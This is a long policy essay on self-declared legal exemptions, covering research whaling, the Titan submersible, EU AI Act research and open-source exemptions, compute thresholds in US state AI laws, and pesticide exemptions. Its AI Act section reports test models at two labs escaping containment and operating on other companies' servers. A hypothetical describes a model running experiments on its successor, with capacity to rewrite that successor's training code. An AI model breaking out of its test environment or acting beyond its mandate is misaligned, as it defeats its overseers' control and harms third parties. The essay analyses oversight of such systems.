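### Whales killed for research

The international whaling treaty of 1946 lets each member government permit its citizens to kill as many whales as it thinks fit "for purposes of scientific research". The treaty's catch limits don't apply to these whales. Japan used the exemption lightly at first. Opponents of the hunt often cite a count of about 840 whales killed under Japanese research permits in the three decades before 1986, or fewer than 30 a year.

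A moratorium on commercial whaling took effect in 1986. Japan stopped commercial whaling in the Antarctic in 1987 and sent a research fleet there the next season. Over 18 seasons its first Antarctic research programme killed about 6,700 minke whales, or roughly 370 a year. A second programme killed 853 in its first season, 2005–06.

This pattern fits relabelling, because the exempt activity grew quickly just as the regulated activity stopped. Even with the exemption, though, Japan's catch of Antarctic minke whales fell by about four-fifths from the nearly 2,000 a season its fleet had taken in its last commercial years. Japan also argued, on scientific grounds, that only research could show whether whale stocks could support hunting again.

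The treaty obliges governments to report every research permit, and its rules also require them to submit proposed permits in advance so that a committee of scientists can comment. The exemption was therefore monitored, but governments declared it themselves, and the committee could criticise a permit but not refuse it. Japan reported its permits and its catches, but **reporting alone did not restrain the exemption**, and the catches grew.

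Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice, which ruled on Japan's second Antarctic whaling programme on 31 March 2014. The judges held that whether killing whales counts as research can't depend simply on what the government granting the permit believes. They gave little weight to motive, since officials may have several motives at once. Selling the meat didn't disqualify the programme, because the treaty requires governments to have the whales processed. Checking who did the work wouldn't have helped either, because a research institute ran the hunt.

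The court instead asked whether the programme's design and implementation were "reasonable in relation to achieving its stated objectives". It examined whether Japan needed to kill whales at all, how it had chosen the number, whether it caught as many as planned, and what science the programme produced. Japan had set a target of about 850 minke whales a year without adequately explaining the figure. It killed only 103 in 2012–13, partly because protest ships got in the way, but didn't revise its plans. By the time of the ruling, it had killed about 3,600 minke whales and could cite two peer-reviewed papers. The judges accepted that the programme was broadly scientific but found, by 12 votes to 4, that the permits fell outside the exemption. They also found that Japan had met its duty to submit the permits for review.

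Japan cancelled the permits and killed no whales in the Antarctic the following season. It then began a new programme with a target of 333 a year, well below the old target but above what it had caught in 2012–13. It left the treaty in 2019 and now hunts whales commercially in its own waters.

### The Titan submersible

On 18 June 2023 the Titan, a submersible that carried people to the wreck of the Titanic, imploded and killed all five people aboard. Its operator, the American company OceanGate, had described its dives as research expeditions. Customers paid up to $250,000 each, and the company called them "mission specialists" and treated them as crew.

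The labels mattered because American law has stricter safety rules for vessels that carry paying passengers than for oceanographic research vessels, whose scientific staff don't count as passengers. On paper, a vessel qualifies as a research vessel only if its operator uses it solely for oceanographic research or teaching. OceanGate took scientists on some dives, but it is hard to classify a customer's paid trip to a famous wreck as research or teaching.

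The US Coast Guard published its investigation report in August 2025. The report called the deaths preventable and blamed them mainly on the vessel's design, certification and maintenance and on the company's culture. It also found that OceanGate had avoided scrutiny for years through intimidation, its good reputation and "allowances for scientific operations". The investigators recommended restricting the research-vessel designation for submersibles. They also criticised the handling of a former employee's 2018 complaint to a federal workplace safety agency, which they considered a missed chance to intervene early.

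The method test would have disqualified the Titan more easily than it did the whaling programme, since nobody needed paying guests to answer a scientific question. But nobody applied any test in time, and strict wording in an exemption does little if its users decide for themselves whether they qualify.

### Two exemptions in the EU AI Act

Article 2(6) of the AI Act contains a strictly worded research exemption. It exempts an AI system or model from the whole Act if its provider developed it and put it into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. A finished system in daily use can qualify, as long as it is used only for research.

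Under Article 2(8), the Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development on a system or model before it goes on the market or into service, even if the purpose is entirely commercial. A company developing a tool to sell next year is exempt until it sells the tool or starts using it.

Both parts of the "sole purpose" condition matter. The table follows the analysis in *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026), which uses medical examples.

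| Case | Developed only for research? | Used only for research? | Exempt under Article 2(6)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A university builds a system to study cancer images and never diagnoses anyone with it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Doctors later start diagnosing patients with that system | Yes | No | No |
| A university buys a company's diagnostic tool and uses it only for studies | No | Yes | No |
| A hospital team sets out to build a diagnostic tool, changes its mind halfway and finishes it as a research tool | Not at first | Yes | Unclear |

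The third answer comes from Recital 25, which is available in the AI Act Explorer, an online edition of the law. Under the recital, any other system that people use for research stays subject to the Act. This is odd, since the university that bought the tool does the same work as the one that built its own. The fourth case is harder because intentions change during a project, and Meszaros and colleagues point out that nobody may be able to prove what the original intention was.

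Neither exemption requires notice or registration, and the developer decides whether it qualifies. But Article 2(8) doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which gives it one boundary that officials can see. Under the Act, real-world testing is temporary testing of a system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory. A hospital could try out a diagnostic system on patients for six months, for example, but it would need their consent and the authorities' approval.

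The Act doesn't define "real-world conditions". Suppose a device in a hospital room records conversations between doctors and patients and sends them to a developer's laboratory, where a diagnostic model makes predictions that no doctor sees. Meszaros and colleagues think this may count as real-world testing, because the model is being used for its intended purpose. If the device were used only to test whether its microphone worked despite background noise, it would probably still be in development. An outsider who saw the device couldn't tell which was happening.

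A developer that wants to avoid asking for approval therefore has a reason to describe a field test as laboratory work. Meszaros and colleagues imagine several ways to do this. In one, a company feeds small amounts of live data into what it calls a simulation. In another, a company splits a diagnostic product into three systems and seeks approval to test only the harmless one, which prepares images. The two that make diagnoses stay in the "laboratory" but still benefit from the test. They warn that anyone who tried these methods on people in the EU would probably be breaking the law.

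### A model that leaves the laboratory by itself

The first real dispute over testing involves a situation the drafters seem not to have had in mind. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office, which has had enforcement powers since 2 August, sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after the summer's breaches by models under test at both companies. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office considered them insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Some lawyers argue that the research exemption puts testing beyond the Act's reach.

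They have a fair textual argument, because Article 2(8) exempts testing that takes place before a model is on the market or in service. The exception for real-world testing doesn't clearly help the AI Office, because it concerns testing a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended these models to break into other companies. But it would be strange to treat a model as confined to the laboratory while it was operating on somebody else's servers.

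The office may not need to win that argument. Both companies sell other models, which the Act covers, and Constantin reports that the requests cover security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. A weakness in how a company contains its test models could also be relevant to how well it manages risks from the models it sells. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open as early as December, with fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales.

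### Does a company's research count as scientific?

Article 2(6) of the AI Act doesn't limit who can claim the exemption, so companies can claim it as well as universities. The Act also doesn't define "scientific", so it's unclear what research qualifies. In EU data protection law, scientific research is interpreted broadly and includes privately funded work and technological development. If the same interpretation applies to the AI Act, much of the work done inside an AI company could qualify. Yew and colleagues note that the article doesn't clearly exclude commercial research.

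Pistillo reads the exemption more narrowly. Recital 25 mentions "product-oriented research" separately and exempts it only until the product enters service. If research aimed at products also counted as scientific, that separate rule would be largely redundant. On this reading, Article 2(6) covers only research that isn't aimed at a product.

Pistillo looks to REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, for where to draw the line between the two kinds of research. REACH makes a similar distinction and sets firmer conditions for each kind. Scientific research on a substance must take place under controlled conditions and use less than one tonne a year. Research aimed at products can use more, but to skip the normal registration, a company must notify the EU's chemicals agency, state the quantity and list the customers taking part. The agency can impose conditions. The exemption lasts five years,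 and the company has to request any extension.

A chemical company therefore can't run a factory indefinitely under a research label without somebody noticing, because it must either keep the quantity small or notify the agency and work within a time limit. The AI Act adopts the distinction between the two kinds of research but sets no limit on quantity or time and requires no notice.

An AI research exemption based on the chemicals definitions could depend on the scale and purpose of the work. Pistillo thinks two kinds of safety work would probably qualify. Interpretability research tries to work out how a model arrives at its answers. Research on "model organisms" studies small models that are deliberately given a flaw, such as a hidden objective, so that researchers can examine it safely. Making chips run more efficiently or fixing weaknesses in current products would not qualify.

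Limiting the exemption by model size could be useful because a mistake with a bigger model could do more harm. If the law exempted only research models trained with less than 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, most university projects would easily qualify, and a company's largest models would have to qualify some other way. Lawmakers could set this limit without treating size as a test of what is scientific. Pistillo concedes that it is a doubtful one, because the Large Hadron Collider is both enormous and pure science.

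Purpose is also a difficult criterion, because good science tends to become useful. A team might develop a new way for models to learn purely out of curiosity, and the company might build its next product on it two years later. Companies' research units also publish work much as universities do. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (Wernick and Meding, 2026) cites commentators who accept that a unit such as Google Health could sometimes qualify. The European Commission's Interoperable Europe portal reports that stakeholders have asked for clearer guidance on using the research exemptions.

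### Keeping commercial work under a research label

Yew and colleagues describe three ways a company could use Article 2(6) against its purpose. All three are hypothetical.

In the simplest case, a company claims the exemption and publishes no findings. It might instead publish findings but leave out the code and documentation that others would need to repeat the work. It could even publish everything, but in a form that only a company with its own hardware and engineers could use. Some scholars think the exemption carries an ethical duty to publish, but the Act doesn't impose one.

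A company could also use research to hold back its rivals. It could attract leading scientists by promising them open-ended work, then patent what they found. The loss of talent and the patents would hinder start-ups. Once the company had fewer competitors, it could turn the research into a product and start complying with the Act.

In the remaining scenario, research data or models end up in commercial projects without anyone planning it. The same people often do research and build products, and records of where data came from are often poor. A company could move work into its research arm knowing that some data or models would probably leak into commercial projects, and deliberately avoid checking.

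These scenarios are easy to overrate. A product has to comply with the Act when it goes on sale, however its maker developed it, so a research label mostly delays the duties on it. But the label can permanently remove oversight of a system that never goes on sale. The second scenario is mainly about competition, and a company could hoard scientists and patents without any exemption. The leak is the most plausible of the three because it takes only carelessness, and it would be the hardest to detect.

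### The complaint from academics

Wernick and Meding worry about nearly the opposite problem, that the exemptions protect too little genuine research. The main AI conferences encourage researchers to publish their models and code along with their papers, and researchers usually upload them to sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face. Article 2(6) covers a system that researchers put into service for research, but it doesn't mention placing one on the market, which under the Act can include making it available free of charge.

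Suppose a doctoral student builds a program that ranks job applicants, to study bias in hiring, and posts it online so that others can check her results. Hiring is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, so if posting the program counts as putting it on the market, she becomes the provider of a high-risk system. She would have to manage its risks for as long as it existed, document her design choices and plan for failures. She could be fined up to €15 million for breaking these rules. An open-source licence wouldn't exempt her from the rules, because the Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover high-risk ones.

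A good reply is that a system reaches the market only through "commercial activity", and a student sharing her work isn't trading. Wernick and Meding disagree. They argue that the Act protects fundamental rights as well as product safety, and that many of the sensitive uses it covers are by public bodies, so "commercial" must include professional work not done for profit. A court might well prefer the narrower reading. Wernick and Meding also admit that regulators are unlikely to go after universities first. Their more realistic fear is that cautious university lawyers will tell researchers not to publish. That fear is as untested as the scenarios for abuse, because the high-risk duties don't apply yet.

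The two complaints are compatible. If Wernick and Meding are right, a researcher who publishes a model may lose the exemption, while a company that keeps its model to itself doesn't run that risk. The wording would then favour secrecy, although openness is much of the reason for exempting science. Wernick and Meding suggest that the Commission confirm when academics may publish, and whether a notice limiting a model to research use protects the person who posted it. They add that companies shouldn't use such relief to escape their own duties. Preventing that would probably require a test of who is claiming the relief, which the Act has so far avoided.

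### Universities in the state laws

New York's exemption did depend on who was doing the work, as well as on the work's purpose. Under the version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025, accredited colleges and universities did not count as large developers "to the extent" that they were engaging in academic research. A university that sold access to its model would lose the exemption for that activity, and a company could not gain the exemption by hiring professors. The clause didn't settle what happens when a company pays for a university's project and then takes the resulting model.

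In both Illinois and California, size thresholds in practice exclude universities from the heavier duties. Many universities take in well over $500 million a year, which puts them above California's revenue threshold, but the state's computing threshold still excludes them because none has announced a model above it. An academic exemption in such a law therefore changes little today. It would start to matter if training became much cheaper, or if a government built computers powerful enough for universities to train models above the threshold.

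### A model that experiments on its successor

Suppose a company uses a model, A, to improve the model that will replace it, B. Model A proposes changes to B's training, runs experiments to test them, and reads the results. In one month it runs 1,000 experiments. Of these, 700 test training methods for B, 200 test ways to use the company's chips more efficiently, and 100 are interpretability studies.

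Nearly all of the 1,000 experiments are research in their method, since Model A varies one thing at a time and keeps better records than most people do. But the purpose of 900 of them is to serve a product, and their results go into B. Perhaps a few of the interpretability findings go into papers.

Under the AI Act, the same experiment can be exempt for one model and not for the other. Article 2(8) exempts the work done *on* B until B enters service, but Pistillo points out that it doesn't concern research done *by* a model. Model A is already in use, so it needs its own exemption. Article 2(6) looks like a poor fit, because most of A's work is aimed at a product, and A probably writes ordinary software for the company as well.

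If nobody outside the company has ever used A, the company could also argue that A isn't legally a general-purpose model at all. The Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and this exclusion doesn't require research to be the only purpose. A regulator could reply that building A into a working system put it on the market, but the law is unsettled on whether that holds for purely internal systems, as it is on other internal use.

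The company might also give the 100 interpretability studies to a separate copy of A and use that copy only for science. But it didn't develop the underlying model only for science, and Pistillo leaves open whether it is enough to build the surrounding system for research when the model inside it is a general one. If one of those studies led to a technique that made B far more capable, it would also be unclear under the Act whether the copy had been exempt all along. Meszaros and colleagues raise the same question about research that turns out to be worth money.

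An official could answer the whaling judges' question more easily than any question about the company's motives, by comparing what the copy was supposed to find out with what it had the means to do. If a study needed 300 chips and the copy had 30,000, or if a model meant only to examine B could also rewrite B's training code, the research wouldn't explain the difference. The company's own records would show this, but the official would first have to learn that the copy existed, and the company has no duty to announce that it is relying on the research exemption.

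Most of these questions don't arise under California's law, because its duties on internal use have no exception for research. If A were a frontier model and the company a large frontier developer, the company's usual duties would cover all 1,000 of A's experiments, even if the company called them all science.

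## Exemptions for small developers and open-weight models

California makes no exception for research, but it exempts small developers and small models. New York, Illinois and the EU have size limits too. A size limit is easier to apply than a test of purpose, because nobody has to work out what a company was trying to do. But lawmakers are worried about risk, which is only loosely related to size.

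### Revenue, staff and computing

Revenue is a sensible basis for deciding which developers should bear an expensive duty, because it shows roughly what they can afford. A developer with $2 billion in sales can pay for a safety team, while one with $2 million can't. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a start-up can raise billions from investors and train a very capable model before it sells anything.

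Staff numbers, which EU law uses alongside turnover, also indicate a company's ability to comply. They reflect risk a little in a factory, where more workers means more people who could get hurt, but barely at all in AI, where 40 engineers can build a model that millions of people use.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, comes closest to measuring risk. More compute has generally produced more capable models, and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. LawAI, a legal think tank, calls compute thresholds "an excellent initial filter" but wants lawmakers to combine them with tiers, exemptions and tests of what models can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) explains that compute in initial training has become a weaker stand-in for capability because developers now get more of their gains from reinforcement learning, a later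 stage of training, and from inference. California's threshold counts compute used for reinforcement learning but not for inference.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". That seems right, but a threshold also gives companies a reason to stay below it.

### Firms that stay small and firms that only report being small

In France, many labour duties begin when a firm has 50 employees, such as sharing profits with staff and following a special procedure for large layoffs. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found an unusual cluster of firms just below 50 employees, a pattern called bunching. They estimated that the duties were equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labour, which is €46,000 a year for a firm with 50 employees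 who each cost €40,000. They estimated the loss to the economy at 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely.

Those estimates assume the firms in the cluster are as small as they report. The economist Philippe Askenazy and his co-authors instead attribute much of the cluster to under-reporting. For example, a firm might employ 55 people but declare 49.

If a firm stops hiring at 49 employees, the economy loses jobs and output, but the official figures are correct. If it hires 55 people and declares 49, the economy loses little, but the figures omit six workers and all 55 miss out on legal protections intended for them.

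For AI, it matters even more whether a developer actually stays below a compute limit or only reports that it did. A developer that stops training just below the limit may end up with a weaker and safer model, which is an acceptable result for a safety law. A developer that crosses the limit and reports a lower number has a more powerful model but avoids the duties that should come with it.

Firms may also be slow to grow again after a limit rises. US securities rules let smaller listed companies disclose less, and in 2018 regulators raised the size limit. Earlier research had found companies cutting investment to stay below the old limit. Voelcker (2022), in *Persistent Costs of Disclosure Exemption Regulation*, an MIT thesis, found that these companies did not reverse the cuts for at least two years after the change. This is one study of one rule, but it suggests that lawmakers can't undo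 the effects of a badly set limit just by moving it.

None of this is evidence that size exemptions keep growing. A cluster below 50 employees can stay the same size for decades.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports that critics worry AI developers will likewise stay just under California's limits on compute or revenue. The incentive to do so looks weak at present. A company that can spend $100 million or more on training has little reason to train a less capable model just to avoid publishing a safety framework, especially as the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The incentive would be stronger if the law required outside testing at every stage, as Governor Newsom has recommended.

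### Two companies under California's law

The table compares the duties in SB 53's two tiers.

| Provision | Frontier developer (model above 10^26 operations) | Large frontier developer (also has revenue above $500 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Report published with each new model | Basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions | The same, plus summaries of risk assessments |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
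| Protection for safety staff who report serious dangers | Yes | Yes, plus an anonymous internal channel |
| Published safety framework, which the developer must follow | No | Yes |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | No | Yes |
| Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Not provided for | Yes |

Suppose a company has $5 billion in revenue and its largest model took 9×10^25 operations to train. It has none of these duties, because revenue matters only for a developer that has crossed the compute threshold. The California Legislature closed one way around the threshold by counting later training by the same developer towards the total, so a little over 10^25 further operations would bring the company under the law. The duties also begin when a developer starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold. Until then, the company doesn't have to tell anyone how close it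 is.

A leading company's main product could plausibly fall below SB 53's limit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that OpenAI used 6.6×10^25 operations to train GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. Epoch labels the estimate speculative, and SB 53 was not yet law, so the figure is not evidence that OpenAI was trying to avoid its requirements.

Under SB 53, a start-up with $400 million in revenue and a model trained with 2×10^26 operations must publish the basic report and tell the state about critical safety incidents. It doesn't need a safety framework or have to send summaries about internal use, and its published report can leave out what its safety tests found. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the clause that sets fines covers only large frontier developers, so SB 53 provides no fine if the start-up breaks these rules.

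The revenue test uses the previous calendar year's revenue. If the start-up's revenue for 2027 passes $500 million in March, the heavier duties still don't apply until January 2028. Money from investors doesn't count as revenue, and an investor's revenue counts only if the investor controls the start-up or the two are under common control. A laboratory with $10 billion in the bank but little revenue could therefore train one of the world's most powerful models and stay in the lighter tier.

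An outsider would struggle to tell which side of the compute line either company was on. When a developer doesn't publish enough detail, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its test scores, but in checks against known figures these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, about the same factor that separates the two models in the example. Errors that large would also make a cluster of models just below 10^26 hard to see in the data, even if one existed.

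Officials are hardly better placed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that regulators using compute thresholds have no independent technical means of checking whether developers report their compute correctly or disclose every relevant training run. A developer below the line decides for itself that it is exempt, and it files nothing. **California's compute exemption is thus both self-declared and unmonitored.**

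Even careful observers can miscount the models that meet a threshold. Brookings wrote after the governor signed SB 53 that no current model met the law's threshold, but Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 3 had passed it in February 2025.

### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York and Illinois now use California's compute threshold, according to Maldonado in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Unlike California's, New York's original version included a minimum computing cost of $100 million and covered distilled models, which are usually smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. Amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions.

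These changes have opposite effects. With the cost minimum gone, the law will still cover a model that crosses 10^26 operations after chips become cheaper. But removing the clause on distillation widens the exemption, because a small model that has inherited much of a larger one's ability can fall outside the law. Legislators made this second change nine months before the act was due to take effect.

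The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer can rebut this by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough, and can change the threshold without new legislation. These rules give developers less certainty, but they also prevent developers from relying on the threshold alone to keep a very capable model exempt.

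### How a fixed limit drifts both ways

California's limit of 10^26 operations covers more models each year because training runs are getting larger. The compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November. A developer that used 10^25 operations for its largest model this year and increased its compute at that rate would cross the limit in about 17 months. Computing is also getting cheaper. The performance that a dollar of AI chips buys has risen by 49 percent a year since 2023. If that continued, a training run that needs $100 million worth of chips today would need about $30 million worth in three years.

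Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. One company may have several of these models, so the number of regulated developers should grow more slowly. Maldonado objects that lawmakers meant to cover only a handful of systems and will end up imposing duties on many that pose no catastrophic risk.

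Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls severalfold each year, perhaps tenfold or more, but stresses that the evidence is very uncertain. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. Suppose that training a model with a certain ability to find and exploit software flaws takes 5×10^26 operations today. The table shows how soon a developer could train a model with that ability and stay under California's limit.

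| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until the model fits under 10^26 |
|---|---|
| 3 times | About 18 months |
| 10 times | About 8 months |
| 60 times | About 5 months |

A model trained with less compute than the California and EU limits already seems to have matched one trained with far more. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 after training it with an estimated 5.8×10^24 operations. The model scores 148 on Epoch's index of general capability. Grok 4, which xAI released six months earlier, scores 147 and used an estimated 5×10^26 operations, about 86 times as many. The margins of error overlap almost completely, so the two models are effectively tied. Epoch calls its compute estimate for Grok 4 speculative, but even if it were ten times too high, Kimi K2.5 would still have used far less compute. Kimi K2.5's training compute was far below California's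 limit and below the EU's, though more than half of the latter.

The exemption can therefore cover a smaller share of leading developers while growing in weight, meaning that the models it still covers become more dangerous.

Epoch concluded that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or raise the compute threshold over time. *The Closing Window* concludes that governments must lower the threshold once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it. Both conclusions follow from their premises, but a single threshold can't keep the list of regulated models short and the dangerous models on it for long. *The Closing Window* predicts that compute thresholds will become unworkable if one consumer graphics chip is ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

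Maldonado would have a federal agency define frontier models by their capabilities and update the definition regularly. This would cover efficient models like Kimi, but a developer can't be sure what a model will be able to do until it has trained and tested it. Defining the frontier relative to the best models is also risky. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon is still dangerous after a better model comes out, but a definition that moved with the frontier would eventually exempt it, unless lawmakers tied the definition to a fixed level of danger.

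### Mid-sized companies in the EU

The EU AI Act has always had easier terms for small and medium-sized companies, which under EU definitions have fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. The amending law of July 2026 added a category for "small mid-cap" companies, which can have up to 749 staff and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows the new category in the Act's definitions and statement of purpose.

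The relief the Commission had proposed to extend included simpler technical documentation and gentler treatment when authorities set fines. It lightens duties but isn't a full exemption, since a mid-sized company that sells a high-risk hiring tool must still manage the tool's risks. But its scope has clearly grown, because the staff limit has tripled before the high-risk duties begin in December 2027.

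The change has a reasonable purpose. A company that hires its 250th employee shouldn't suddenly face the same paperwork as a multinational, and the French evidence suggests that some firms would avoid making that hire or reporting it. But the extension only moves this jump in obligations to a higher headcount. If the relief is valuable, firms may start to cluster just below 750 employees.

Company size is also an odd way to sort AI systems by risk. A hiring tool from a company with 700 staff can unfairly reject as many people as one from a company with 7,000. The extension makes most sense for documentation, where the fixed cost is a greater burden on smaller companies.

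### Open-source exemptions in the EU

The AI Act has two exemptions for open-source AI. One covers AI systems that developers release under free and open-source licences. It doesn't apply to high-risk systems, to prohibited practices such as certain kinds of manipulation, or to systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots that must tell people they are talking to a machine. The exemption therefore mostly benefits software that would have had few duties anyway.

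The other exemption covers general-purpose models. A developer that publishes its model's weights and basic technical information under such a licence doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation that the Act otherwise requires for regulators and for companies building on the model. It must still respect copyright and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption ends if the model poses systemic risk.

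That last condition makes the exemption depend on the compute threshold. A developer of an open model trained with 6×10^24 operations would normally keep the exemption, however well the model performed, unless the Commission designated the model. For the exemption to stay within its purpose, officials must notice capable models below the threshold and act on what they find.

A company might also call a model open when its licence restricts use. Epoch classifies open-weight models by whether their licences restrict use, and it puts Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 in the restricted group. There can be good reasons for such restrictions, like forbidding harmful uses, but a model with them may not qualify as free and open-source under the Act.

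California's SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify, so publishing a frontier model's weights requires the same report as selling access to it. A company that downloads and adapts those weights probably doesn't become a frontier developer, because the definition depends on how much of the company's own computing it has used or intends to use.

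### The American testing framework

The federal framework for testing models before release, which the White House showed to leading AI companies in August 2026, exempts open-weight models from American companies, including the chipmaker Nvidia. Only makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking and cybersecurity abilities are expected to submit them, Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* for The Wall Street Journal.

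The exemption matters even though the scheme is voluntary. Industry executives told the newspaper that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns emerged afterwards.

Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that models exempt at first might face review later if they achieved a breakthrough in capability. It is hard to know how that would work because the framework was still unpublished in September. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, so small developers may be relying on an exemption whose terms they have never read.

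The rule also creates a perverse incentive, because it is lightest for the releases that are hardest to undo. Suppose a company has a model that is very good at breaking into computers. The government may ask to test the model before release if the company keeps it closed, but expects no test if the company publishes the weights. Once the weights are public, anyone can remove the model's safeguards, and the company can never recall it. Still, few companies would give away a valuable model just to avoid a voluntary review.

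### Competition and openness

Open-weight developers often have much less money than their competitors. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. A delay or a large compliance bill would hurt companies like MiniMax or Zhipu more than it would hurt Anthropic.

Customers gain when firms compete to supply open-weight models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) points out that many firms can offer the same model because anyone can in principle run it. A technology executive told Axios that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine work (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). A hospital or bank can also run an open model on its own machines, without sending private records to a supplier or depending on that supplier's prices.

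The White House also has a competitive reason for exempting open models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes an administration that wants to limit security risks without losing the technology race to Beijing. If American open models had to wait for a review and Chinese ones didn't, some customers would download the Chinese ones instead. American developers would lose business, and the review would prevent little harm.

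Openness can improve safety too. Outside researchers and officials can study an open model's inner workings, test it without its maker's permission and publish what they find. *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 after its release. Publishing the weights also reveals that a model exists, even if the developer files nothing, so an exemption for open models leaves much less hidden than one for internal use. Officials still can't see how the developer tested the model before release, how many people run private copies or what those people have changed.

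Finally, open models have so far trailed the best closed ones, by four months on average in early 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cyber abilities at six to seven months in October. If the government tests the leading closed models, it gets some warning of what open models will soon be able to do, and defenders have time to fix weaknesses.

These arguments support lighter rules for many open models, but they don't justify exempting all of them. The argument about small developers doesn't apply to Nvidia, one of the world's richest companies. An exemption based on a developer's resources would cover start-ups but not Nvidia. The argument about Chinese rivals holds only while a Chinese model is about as capable as the American one. If an American company were about to release the most capable open model in the world, testing it first could prevent harm that existing open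 models don't make possible.

A six-month gap is useful only if people act during it. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. This shows that open models can already do the kind of thing the American framework is meant to test for. It isn't a failure of the open-weight exemption, because the framework would not have covered GLM-5.3 even without the exemption.

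A short notice before release would address much of the concern about cost. An American developer could tell the government before publishing the weights of a model above a certain level of cyber ability, and officials could ask to test the few models that worried them. Small projects would fall below that level and wouldn't have to give notice. A developer near the level would first have to test its own model, but this costs far less than training one. It is harder to say what officials could do if a test went badly, since under a voluntary scheme the developer could publish the weights anyway.

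## Whether reporting keeps exemptions in check

A short notice is a small burden for a developer, but it isn't obvious that notices restrain anyone. Japan reported its research whaling, and its catches still grew. But whaling is only one case, and it differs from other exempt activities in many ways. Better evidence comes from places where officials monitored two similar exemptions differently, or changed how they monitored one.

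### Two exemptions for the same pesticide

Methyl bromide is a gas that kills pests in soil, buildings and cargo. Because it damages the ozone layer, the countries in the Montreal Protocol agreed to stop producing and importing it, developed countries by 2005 and developing countries by 2015. They exempted "critical" uses, such as treating the soil of a strawberry nursery, and quarantine uses, which keep pests from crossing borders. Quarantine here includes fumigating exports just before shipment when the destination country requires it.

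A government that wants to allow a critical use must first nominate it. It must show that there is no technically and economically feasible alternative and that existing stocks can't meet the need. A committee of specialists checks the evidence and can recommend a smaller amount. The treaty's members then approve a tonnage for one year. For quarantine uses, a government only has to report the amount. There is no cap, and no committee decides whether a substitute would work.

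The approved tonnages for critical uses come from the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024).

| Year | Developed countries (tonnes) | Developing countries (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16,050 | Not yet subject to the ban |
| 2008 | 6,990 | Not yet subject to the ban |
| 2011 | 2,343 | Not yet subject to the ban |
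| 2014 | 484 | Not yet subject to the ban |
| 2017 | 35 | 255 |
| 2020 | 34 | 55 |
| 2023 | 34 | 19 |
| 2024 | 3.9 | 0 |

For 2025, the committee received one nomination, from Canada, for 2.85 tonnes. Quarantine use has stayed at around 10,000 tonnes a year for more than two decades, according to the Ozone Secretariat (2024). It was about 8,100 tonnes in 2022.

The table shows permissions, which can differ from actual use. In 2005 users consumed only about 11,500 of the 16,050 tonnes permitted. American companies held nearly 10,000 tonnes of old stock that year, and some users could draw on it as the permissions shrank. But at the rate of American critical use in 2005, that stock would have lasted less than a year and a half, so it can't explain two decades of decline.

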